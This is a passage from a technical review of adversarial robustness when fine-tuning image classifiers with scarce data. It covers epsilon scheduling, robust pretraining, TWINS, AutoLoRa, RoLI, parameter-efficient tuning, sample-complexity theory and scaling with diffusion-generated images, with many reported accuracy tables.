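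The choice is easier at 8/255, because constant attacks nearly always failed. With the Swin on CUB, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 45.89% to 74.80% and robust accuracy from 13.60% to 21.07%. Robust accuracy fell in only three of the 30 combinations at 8/255 in the paper's table.

Full AutoAttack hardly changed the results that Ngnawé and colleagues checked with it. For the Swin trained on the schedule at 4/255, it lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars.

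Several earlier studies had claimed that robust pretraining is essential for robustness. Results with the schedule weaken that claim but do not refute it. A robustly pretrained Swin, fine-tuned on Aircraft with constant attacks at 4/255, reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. A Swin with ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned with the schedule, reached almost the same clean accuracy, 73.8%, but only 32.0% robust accuracy.

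### Timing of the attacks

The turning points of the schedule affect how much robustness it gives up. Ngnawé and colleagues varied them for the Swin on Cars, here at 4/255:

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20% | 31.90% | 45.89% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% | 63.95% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% | 66.64% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% | 1.74% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.00% | 47.30% | 67.09% |
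| 12 | 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% | 66.41% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.80% | 35.80% | 63.25% |

The first row shows training with constant attacks. Its robust accuracy is 31.90% in this table and 29.70% in the main results, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The gradual increase matters more than the clean start. When training switched suddenly from clean images to full-strength attacks at epoch 12, the network lost what it had learned and never recovered. A steady increase over the whole run, with no clean phase, performed nearly as well as the standard schedule. Reaching full strength earlier, at epoch 25 or 30, raised robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points over the standard schedule but lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points. An earlier T₂ might therefore reduce the losses on Dogs, although the comparison covers only this backbone and dataset.

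Training directly for expected robustness, by drawing a random perturbation size between zero and the target at each epoch, did worse than the schedule. With the Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, random sizes gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, while the schedule gave 73.8% and 32.0%. Half of the random sizes are above 2/255, so strong attacks are likely in the first few epochs, when they do the most harm.

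Ngnawé and colleagues also tested an automatic version, which starts raising the perturbation size once validation accuracy stops improving and keeps raising it until training ends. On Aircraft, it gave the Swin 73.3% clean accuracy and 29.4% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly less than the fixed schedule did.

The station could not copy either version directly. CUB's standard training set has about 30 photographs of each of 200 species, so an epoch contains many weight updates. With 25 photographs, an epoch may be a single update, so 12 clean epochs would barely begin to train the new head. The station would have to schedule the turning points by updates instead of epochs, and the automatic version would need some of the station's few photographs for validation.

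## Keeping the robustness of a robustly pretrained model

Some research groups have published backbones that they pretrained on perturbed ImageNet images. A field station that uses one of these starts with robust features and needs to keep them while the network learns the five species. The station may also wonder about clean accuracy, since robust networks make more mistakes on ImageNet itself than ordinary ones.

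### Clean accuracy from robust weights

Lower accuracy on ImageNet does not necessarily mean lower accuracy on new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared robust and standard ResNets on 12 image datasets, without any attacks during fine-tuning or testing. Their robust pretraining limited the perturbation δ to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of size 3 changes each value by about 2/255.

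For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and, for the robust networks, the best ε. They then measured accuracy again with new random seeds. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird photographs.

| Dataset | Frozen backbone, standard | Frozen backbone, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
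| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With a frozen backbone, the robust weights did at least slightly better on every dataset. More than half of the average gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets, and the average without them is 2.7 points. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is less than one point.

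The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. So the backbone that gives the highest clean accuracy on birds or aircraft may have little robustness to transfer. Salman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the level of detail in the images. A robust network learns to ignore small changes, including some that distinguish similar classes. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, which makes their details too large for the network to ignore. When they shrank all the datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy on the others varied with ε almost exactly as it had on CIFAR.

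Among six equally robust architectures (trained at ε = 3), ImageNet accuracy still predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy almost perfectly (R² = 0.97). But even the least accurate of them, with 41.03% on ImageNet, reached 95.99% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 95.55% reached by a standard network of the same architecture with 60.97% on ImageNet.

### Why robust features transfer

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s 14,400 times on six datasets, using 100 to 25,600 clean training images. Robust weights helped most with few images and on the datasets least like ImageNet, which contain house numbers and Japanese characters. Both findings are encouraging for a station with 25 photographs, although the smallest training sets had four times as many.

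Their explanation is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the robust network classified 20.1% of images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust network also did better on photographs with fine detail removed.

They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. For the robust network, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard network. The robust network therefore seems to classify a blue car by its resemblance to other cars, while the standard one may rely on a training image of a red truck.

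Shape can't be the whole explanation, though. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with altered textures, and these transferred less well than robust networks on every dataset.

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found the opposite effect on clean accuracy. With new heads trained on frozen ImageNet backbones, robust weights gave 88.33% on CIFAR-10 and standard weights 90.49%, and on CIFAR-100 standard weights led by 4 points. Utrera and colleagues attribute this to the type of limit on the perturbation, because Shafahi and colleagues had capped the change to any single pixel at 5/255. In Utrera and colleagues' own experiments, a backbone trained with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 3 did better than ones trained with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 or 8/255.

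These limits differ in size as well as type. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a ‖δ‖₂ of about 6.1, twice what the first backbone had to withstand, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Salman and colleagues' standard networks also look weak on CIFAR. Their best frozen one scored 81.29% on CIFAR-10, 9 points less than Shafahi and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-50. This weak baseline exaggerates the gain from robust weights.

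Later studies of robust transfer have mostly assumed the gain in clean accuracy. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu et al., 2023) cites it, but its own clean fine-tuning starts only from robust weights. To transfer robustness, it and other studies use backbones trained at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255, where the evidence for higher clean accuracy is weaker.

### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

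To locate a network's robustness, Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few of their 17 blocks to random weights, and trained only those blocks on clean images. Retraining the head and the layer before it slightly raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, but robustness suddenly collapsed as they retrained more blocks. The robustness was therefore mainly in the backbone's features, and a new head trained on clean images could preserve it.

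Robustness also carried over in part to new classes. With a frozen robust backbone from CIFAR-100 and a new head for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 72.05% and robust accuracy was 17.70%, compared with 83.05% and 0.00% for a standard backbone. Always predicting the same class would score 10%, so the inherited robustness was real but small. With a robust ImageNet backbone, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.66% at 5/255, compared with 53.11% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself.

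Training the whole network on clean images removes most of this protection, and the new head is one reason. Let z be an image's features, w_c the head's weights for class c, and p_c the probability the network gives that class. For an image of class k, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

Σ p_c w_c − w_k.

An untrained head for the station's five species gives each a probability of about 0.2. For a heron photograph, the gradient it passes to the backbone is then −0.8 times the heron weights plus 0.2 times the sum of the other four species' weights. These weights are random, so the first updates change the backbone in an arbitrary direction, even if its features already separate the species well. Once the head gives herons a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally, the gradient is one sixteenth as large for weights of the same size.

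Researchers call the resulting damage feature distortion. Hua and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that it lowers accuracy on images unlike the training images.

Fine-tuning the whole network can destroy robustness even when the head has already been trained. Shafahi and colleagues trained only the head for the first half of the run and the whole network for the second half, with almost no constraint on how far the features could move. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 89.07%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. The loss on clean images does not penalise the backbone for becoming less robust, however good the head is.

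### Penalising changes to the features

Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss, which they adapted from a method called Learning without Forgetting:

L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂.

Here g is the backbone during fine-tuning and g₀ is the original robust one. The larger λ is, the closer the features have to stay to the originals. These are the results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

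| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At λ = 0.005, the network kept the robustness of the frozen backbone and gained 7 points of clean accuracy, without adversarial training on the new task.

The same paper contains one of the few tests with very little data. Shafahi and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet backbone and varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. With very few images, training only a new head on clean images gave higher clean and robust accuracy than robust fine-tuning of the whole network. With more images, robust fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy. For a station with five photographs per species, training only a new head would probably work better, and it would also avoid the computation needed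 to generate attacks.

They found that replacing the linear head with a deeper one can make a model look more robust than it is. On a standard backbone, a head with five hidden layers gave 6.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but 0.00% under an attack whose loss does not flatten out when the network is very confident. The extra layers had only hidden the gradient. With a robust backbone, robustness held up under the second attack too.

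CARTL (2021) also avoids adversarial training on the new task. Its pretraining keeps the features of clean and perturbed images close together, and its fine-tuning restricts the layers so they do not enlarge small differences.

Penalising changes to the pretrained features works less well when fine-tuning is adversarial. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) added the penalty to robust fine-tuning of an ImageNet ResNet-50. It improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 it slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data had much the same effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that both methods constrain the network too strongly. The penalty adds less here because adversarial training already optimises for robustness, whereas in clean fine-tuning only the penalty preserves it.

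### Two sets of batch statistics

Liu and colleagues' own method, TWINS, preserves much less. Many ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of each internal signal and divide by its standard deviation. During training, these statistics normally come from the current batch of images. TWINS trains two versions of the network that share the same weights. The first uses the statistics stored during robust pretraining, and the second uses those of the current batch. Each version processes half of every batch of perturbed images, and their combined loss updates the weights. After training, only the second version is used.

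The table compares TWINS with ordinary robust fine-tuning, both from a ResNet-50 pretrained at 4/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | TWINS, clean | TWINS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 48.46% | 91.24% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 23.47% | 70.72% | 26.73% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% | 43.85% | 76.86% | 43.69% |
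| CUB | 65.74% | 22.82% | 68.09% | 22.33% |
| Dogs | 60.09% | 12.30% | 64.98% | 14.37% |

TWINS raised clean accuracy on all five datasets, by 2.18 points on average. Robust accuracy rose by 1.21 points on average but fell slightly on Caltech-256 and the CUB bird dataset.

Some of the benefit may come from larger training steps rather than from preserving robustness. If the weights before an ordinary batch normalisation layer double, the standard deviation doubles too, so the output stays the same but the gradient halves. With fixed statistics, the gradient doesn't shrink in this way, and the network can take larger steps without becoming unstable. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pretraining statistics with zeros and ones, TWINS did worse but still beat ordinary fine-tuning on some datasets.

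The starting weights mattered far more than the method. With ordinary robust fine-tuning on CUB, random starting weights gave 12.38% clean accuracy and 3.73% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255. Standard ImageNet weights gave 53.30% and 19.68%, and robust ImageNet weights gave 65.74% and 26.60%.

Stronger attacks in pretraining also seemed to help. On CIFAR-100, a backbone pretrained at 1/255 gave 65.47% clean accuracy and 24.76% under AutoAttack, and one pretrained at 8/255 gave 69.93% and 27.71%. Robustness dipped at 4/255, but a user who plans robust fine-tuning may still want a more robust backbone than Salman and colleagues would choose for clean images.

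### A separate branch for clean images

Robust fine-tuning often combines a loss on clean images with one on perturbed images, as TRADES does. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) measured the angle between the gradients of these two losses in the backbone. The gradients were often close to perpendicular and sometimes conflicted, so a step that reduced one loss could increase the other.

Their method, AutoLoRa, keeps the clean loss out of the backbone. It adds a low-rank branch BA, as in LoRA, but trains the backbone as well. Clean images pass through the backbone and branch together, perturbed images through the backbone alone. Written with f for the network without the branch and f_BA for the network with it, the loss is

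λ₁ · CE(f_BA(x), y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(f(x′), y) + λ₂ · KL(f(x′), f_BA(x)),

where x′ is the perturbed image and CE is cross-entropy. The first term updates the branch and the head but not the backbone. The last term makes the backbone's predictions for perturbed images resemble the branch's predictions for clean ones, so the backbone still learns from clean images indirectly. The branch adds less than 5% to the number of trainable weights, and the user discards it after training.

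The two λ weights change automatically. Early in training, they put most of the emphasis on teaching the branch to classify clean images. As the branch becomes more accurate, the backbone relies more on the branch's predictions. The learning rate halves when robust validation accuracy stalls, a rule borrowed from how AutoAttack adjusts its step size.

In the figures that Hua and colleagues collected, AutoLoRa averaged 69.62% clean accuracy and 39.32% under 10-step PGD on the same five datasets and with the same type of backbone as TWINS. TWINS averaged 74.38% and 36.41%. AutoLoRa's loss resembles TRADES, so a closer comparison is with the version of TWINS that Liu and colleagues ran with TRADES. That version averaged 69.15% and 36.81%, so AutoLoRa was 2.5 points more robust at almost the same clean accuracy.

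### Six ways to fine-tune

TWINS and AutoLoRa both update the whole backbone. To test whether this is a good idea, Hua and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods: Adapter, LoRA, training only the bias terms, and visual prompt tuning (VPT), which adds a few learnable vectors to the input of each layer. They ran all six methods on perturbed images, starting from both standard and robust ImageNet weights.

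The table shows results for a Swin transformer on Caltech-256. The attacks used perturbations of up to 8/255, with seven PGD steps in training and ten in testing.

| Method | Standard weights, clean | Standard weights, robust | Robust weights, clean | Robust weights, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.71% | 34.77% | 77.35% | 49.13% |
| Adapter | 41.48% | 10.27% | 80.24% | 52.73% |
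| LoRA | 0.29% | 0.28% | 77.02% | 50.25% |
| Bias terms | 1.44% | 1.44% | 79.50% | 52.43% |
| VPT | 45.22% | 18.36% | 79.74% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 25.92% | 0.60% | 81.79% | 54.47% |

The ranking of the methods reversed between standard and robust starting weights. Full fine-tuning was clearly the best from standard weights, and every method that trained only a few weights stayed below 20% robust accuracy. The same was true with a ViT. From robust weights, full fine-tuning was the worst and linear probing was the best. A larger pretraining dataset did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining, since a CLIP ViT stayed below 7% robust accuracy with all six methods.

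Some of the models with low scores learned nothing. LoRA's 0.29% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, is no better than guessing. Hua and colleagues used full-strength attacks from the start, without the epsilon-scheduling that Ngnawé and colleagues later proposed. On CIFAR-10, starting from standard weights reduced robust accuracy much less for some methods. LoRA reached 47.67% robust accuracy from standard weights and 56.88% from robust ones.

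To find out why linear probing does so well, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on clean images, again starting from robust weights. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning of the Swin gave 87.89% clean accuracy but only 0.16% robust accuracy, while linear probing gave 85.01% clean and 47.10% robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning thus gained about 3 points of clean accuracy but lost nearly all the inherited robustness. Adversarial training had to rebuild that robustness under full fine-tuning, but only had to add another 7 points under linear probing.

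A frozen backbone is less useful when its features do not suit the new images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial linear probing reached only 37.30% robust accuracy, compared with 59.12% for full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues found a way to predict this from clean images alone. When ordinary linear probing nearly matched ordinary full fine-tuning in clean accuracy, adversarial linear probing tended to match or beat adversarial full fine-tuning in robustness. The correlation was 0.896 across 51 models on five datasets. This correlation is probably less certain than it sounds, because each point compares two models and the same models appear in many points.

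### Training the head adversarially first

Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) combines the two approaches. It first freezes the backbone and trains a new head on perturbed images. It then continues adversarial training with full fine-tuning or a parameter-efficient method, starting from that head instead of a random one. The second stage begins with small gradients and an already robust network.

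Averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. It helped full fine-tuning most. Each cell below gives clean and then robust accuracy for the Swin, under 10-step PGD at 8/255:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, RoLI | Linear probing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12% | 94.18 / 60.85% | 84.16 / 37.30% |
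| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62% | 76.25 / 37.38% | 67.65 / 25.46% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13% | 83.78 / 55.42% | 81.79 / 54.47% |
| CUB | 70.83 / 31.55% | 74.28 / 32.03% | 69.88 / 24.56% |
| Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79% | 91.55 / 45.57% | 91.55 / 45.45% |

Much of the average gain in robustness comes from one dataset, Stanford Dogs. Without it, the average gain over the four methods is only 0.7 points. On Dogs, RoLI raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning by almost 21 points, but the second stage added almost nothing to what linear probing had already achieved. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone had probably learned these breeds in pretraining.

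RoLI lowered robust accuracy with three of the four methods on CUB, the dataset most like the station's task. With bias terms, for instance, it fell from 29.88% to 25.70%. Full fine-tuning with RoLI still did best on CUB on both measures.

A head trained on clean images gives part of the benefit of one trained on perturbed images and takes less computation to train. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 49.13% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.85% from a head trained on clean images and 55.42% from one trained on perturbed images. More than half of the gain therefore came from not starting with a random head, which fits the feature-distortion account. On CIFAR-10, a head trained on clean images made almost no difference to robustness.

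RoLI with full fine-tuning averaged 84.01% clean and 46.25% robust accuracy, well above TWINS and AutoLoRa. The comparison is unfair to those two methods because they used ResNet-50s, while RoLI used a Swin. Even with a random head, full fine-tuning of the Swin averaged 76.28% clean and 40.04% robust accuracy, higher than both methods on both measures.

### Cheaper attacks and a second test of RoLI

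Training fewer weights does little to shorten adversarial training, because computing the attacks takes most of the time. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed the training of a Swin on Caltech-256. Ordinary linear probing took 0.71 hours, linear probing with 7-step PGD took 11.98 hours, and full fine-tuning with the same attack took 13.50 hours.

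Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. A network trained from scratch with this attack can suddenly lose all robustness to PGD while learning to resist the one-step attack. This collapse occurred in a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch at 8/255. Full fine-tuning from robust weights collapsed at 16/255 but not at 8/255, and linear probing was stable even at 32/255. They suggest that restricting changes to the features keeps the network away from the solutions that cause the collapse.

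Across five datasets, one-step training of the Swin took a quarter of the time and slightly raised clean accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. AutoAttack tests on two of the datasets showed similarly small differences. All these models started from robust weights, so the results do not extend to a station that has only a standard backbone.

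Zhao and Bagchi also tested RoLI again on Dogs, with PGD in both stages. These are the results for the Swin under 10-step PGD:

| Method | 4/255, clean | 4/255, robust | 8/255, clean | 8/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 69.11% | 39.28% | 65.28% | 24.48% |
| Full fine-tuning, RoLI | 89.39% | 64.64% | 86.15% | 36.56% |
| Linear probing | 91.47% | 68.96% | 88.02% | 34.15% |
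| Bias terms, random head | 89.34% | 66.93% | 86.19% | 37.18% |

RoLI again did much better than full fine-tuning with a random head. But at 4/255, the perturbation size used in pretraining, its second stage made the network worse than linear probing alone. At 8/255, the second stage helped, since the frozen features had not been trained against attacks of that size. Training only the bias terms did about as well as RoLI at both sizes, in a single stage.

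The ranking of methods again depended on the dataset. On Oxford Flowers at 4/255, robust accuracy was 62.37% with linear probing, 68.37% with full fine-tuning and 69.78% with tuning the bias terms. Absolute figures also varied between studies. For adversarial linear probing on Dogs at 8/255, Hua and colleagues had measured 45.45% with the same type of network and attack. That was 11 points higher than Zhao and Bagchi's figure, a larger gap than several of the differences between methods.

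## Data, computing budget and training from scratch

A station with 25 photographs has little choice but to start from pretrained weights. If it collects thousands and can pay for more computing, it could adversarially train a whole network, perhaps even from random weights, and pretraining might then add little. As data and computing grow, the advantage of pretraining shrinks more slowly for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, because robust accuracy takes more examples to learn and each adversarial training step takes more computation.

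### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Each image has d features. Feature i has mean θᵢ in one class and −θᵢ in the other, with random noise of standard deviation σ around the mean. The learner multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to get weights w. It classifies a new image x by the sign of w·x.

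In an example with 10,000 features, every θᵢ is +1 or −1 and σ = 5. With one training example, each weight is the true value plus noise five times as large, so no single weight is reliable. But the score adds up 10,000 terms, and most of the noise cancels. For a new image of the positive class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right.

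If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, the score can fall by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum. The weights' average size is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and reverses nearly every answer. With 25 training examples, averaging makes the noise five times smaller. The weights' average size falls to about 1.17, the attack lowers the score by only 5,800, and the classifier is almost always right again.

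In general, at noise levels where one example gives 99% clean accuracy, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, robust accuracy is about 50%, the same as always giving one answer. By the ε²√d formula, a 224 × 224 image needs seven times as many examples as a 32 × 32 image at the same ε.

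The gap depends on the data, however. If every feature is exactly −1 or +1, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robust accuracy too. A built-in rounding layer reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap in real networks. Under attack, a wide ResNet classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images without an attack. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The theory assumes a learner with no prior knowledge of the features, so it does not determine how many of the extra examples could come from another dataset.

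### The cost of each update

Attacks make training slow because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. As a rough count, let a forward pass take one unit of computation. A backward pass takes about two, one to carry the gradient back through the layers and one to compute the gradients of the weights, so an ordinary update takes three. A PGD step takes only two because it does not need the weight gradients. Ten steps plus the update therefore take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary update. TRADES also processes the clean image, which raises the total to 26 units, or nearly nine times as much. With three attack steps, TRADES takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

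Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, likewise put the computation needed for ten-step training at nine times that of ordinary training.

### The early case for pretraining

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) wrote *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* in response to doubts about whether pretraining was worthwhile. Other researchers had found that networks trained from random weights for long enough matched pretrained ones on several ordinary vision tasks, in one case with only a tenth of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that pretraining instead improves robustness.

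In one experiment, a wide ResNet was adversarially pretrained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The comparison network started from random weights and was adversarially trained for 100 epochs. Robust accuracy was measured under a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
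|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robustly pretrained | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points. Adversarially training only the head gave robust accuracies of 46.6% and 26.1%, still higher than those of the network trained from scratch. Overlap between the datasets explains little of the gain. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the test with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point.

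The network trained from scratch was a weak baseline by later standards. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a slightly larger wide ResNet that was trained from random weights with no extra images and reached 55.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger AutoAttack. Better training methods have therefore closed most of the 2019 gap between pretraining and training from scratch.

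Robust pretraining can also be done without labels. Self-supervised pretraining trains the network on tasks whose answers come from the image itself, such as predicting its rotation or reassembling shuffled pieces. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists three CIFAR-10 classifiers whose pretraining combined such tasks with adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, the one pretrained on rotations kept 18% accuracy and the other two kept 6% and 3%. The paper compares them with classifiers that had no adversarial training, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what the same weights could reach after robust fine-tuning.

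It proposes training a head on features from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. One version reportedly reached 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. But the classifier adds random noise to each image, which can interfere with an attack. When Huang and colleagues used an attack that averages over the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

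### Training from scratch on generated images

Diffusion models have been more useful as a source of training images. In 2023, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and others published a method that trains a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and then uses it to generate millions more. A classifier with random starting weights then undergoes adversarial training on a mixture of the real and generated images. The method uses no photographs from outside CIFAR-10.

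Huang and colleagues list all the results in the table except the last row, which shows the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
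| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks and training lengths also differ between rows, so the number of images does not explain all of the differences in results. Longer training alone adds little, though. With one million images, going from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. The ViT also has an extra loss term, which Huang and colleagues introduced, that pulls the classifier's features for a perturbed image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. This term raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

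The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, which covers the RobustBench leaderboard, reaches 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy with the same architecture as the last row. (The range of 27% to 64% given earlier for CIFAR-10 comes from a figure caption that the paper's own text contradicts.)

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further scale could take this approach. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss with

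L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains however large both become. According to the fit, someone with 100 times more computing should make the network about 9 times larger and use about 11 times more images. It also suggested that the 2023 record of 70.69% came from a network too large for its data. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59%.

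Bartoldson and colleagues' fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as it took to train their best model. Part of the limit comes from the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best model, and 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Three people are a small sample, but some of the attacked images seem to have no right answer. Assuming that people would get every other image right, the team estimates human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%.

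None of this helps a station with 25 photographs, because the diffusion model needs real images to learn from. A model trained on only 25 would probably produce near-copies of them. The station could use a generator trained on other birds, but it would then be relying on another dataset again.

Pretraining can still help when labelled images are plentiful. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. It reached 70.69% clean accuracy and 48.06% under AutoAttack at 4/255 when trained from random weights, and 74.67% and 54.88% when initialised from DINOv3, a self-supervised model pretrained without attacks. The DINOv3 run included four million generated images, but without them its robust accuracy was 51.62%, still 3.6 points above the network trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 records include no such comparison, so they show how well networks can do from random weights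 but not that random weights are the better start.

### Forty backbones on six small datasets

Most users have between 25 and a million training images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses six datasets in this range, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, showing flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, everyday objects and satellite views. The benchmark includes no networks trained from scratch. It compares 40 pretrained backbones of 5 to 90 million weights, five of them robustly pretrained, and trains each with two losses, the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES. All training attacks took ten steps at 4/255.

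Each combination of backbone and loss was trained in three ways: 50 epochs on all the weights, five epochs on all the weights, and 50 epochs on the head alone. The tests used clean images, images with common corruptions such as blur and snow, and AutoAttack under three perturbation limits, including the 4/255 limit used in training. Six datasets and five kinds of test image give 30 tests. In the main ranking, a model earns points in each test for every model it beats, which favours consistent performance. The table also gives average accuracy over the 30 tests.

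| Training | Highest-ranked robustly pretrained model | Highest-ranked other model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | 9th, 55.4% | 1st, 66.0% |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 1st, 20.2% | 5th, 13.0% |
| Head only, 50 epochs | 1st, 30.4% | 9th, 3.3% |

Robustly pretrained models ranked in the first four places with five epochs and the first eight with a frozen backbone. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt pretrained on unperturbed images from ImageNet-22k ranked first. ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

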